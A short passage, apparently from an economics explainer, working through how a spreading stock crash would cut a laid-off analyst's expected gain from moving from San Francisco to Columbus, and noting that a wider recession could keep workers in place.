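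The analyst would gain less by moving if the crash spread. If falling share prices also reduced the chance of work in Columbus from 80% to 60%, the analyst would have $34,000 there and would gain only $8,500 a year by moving. A wider recession could keep many laid-off workers in San Francisco, as the financial crisis probably did in New York.
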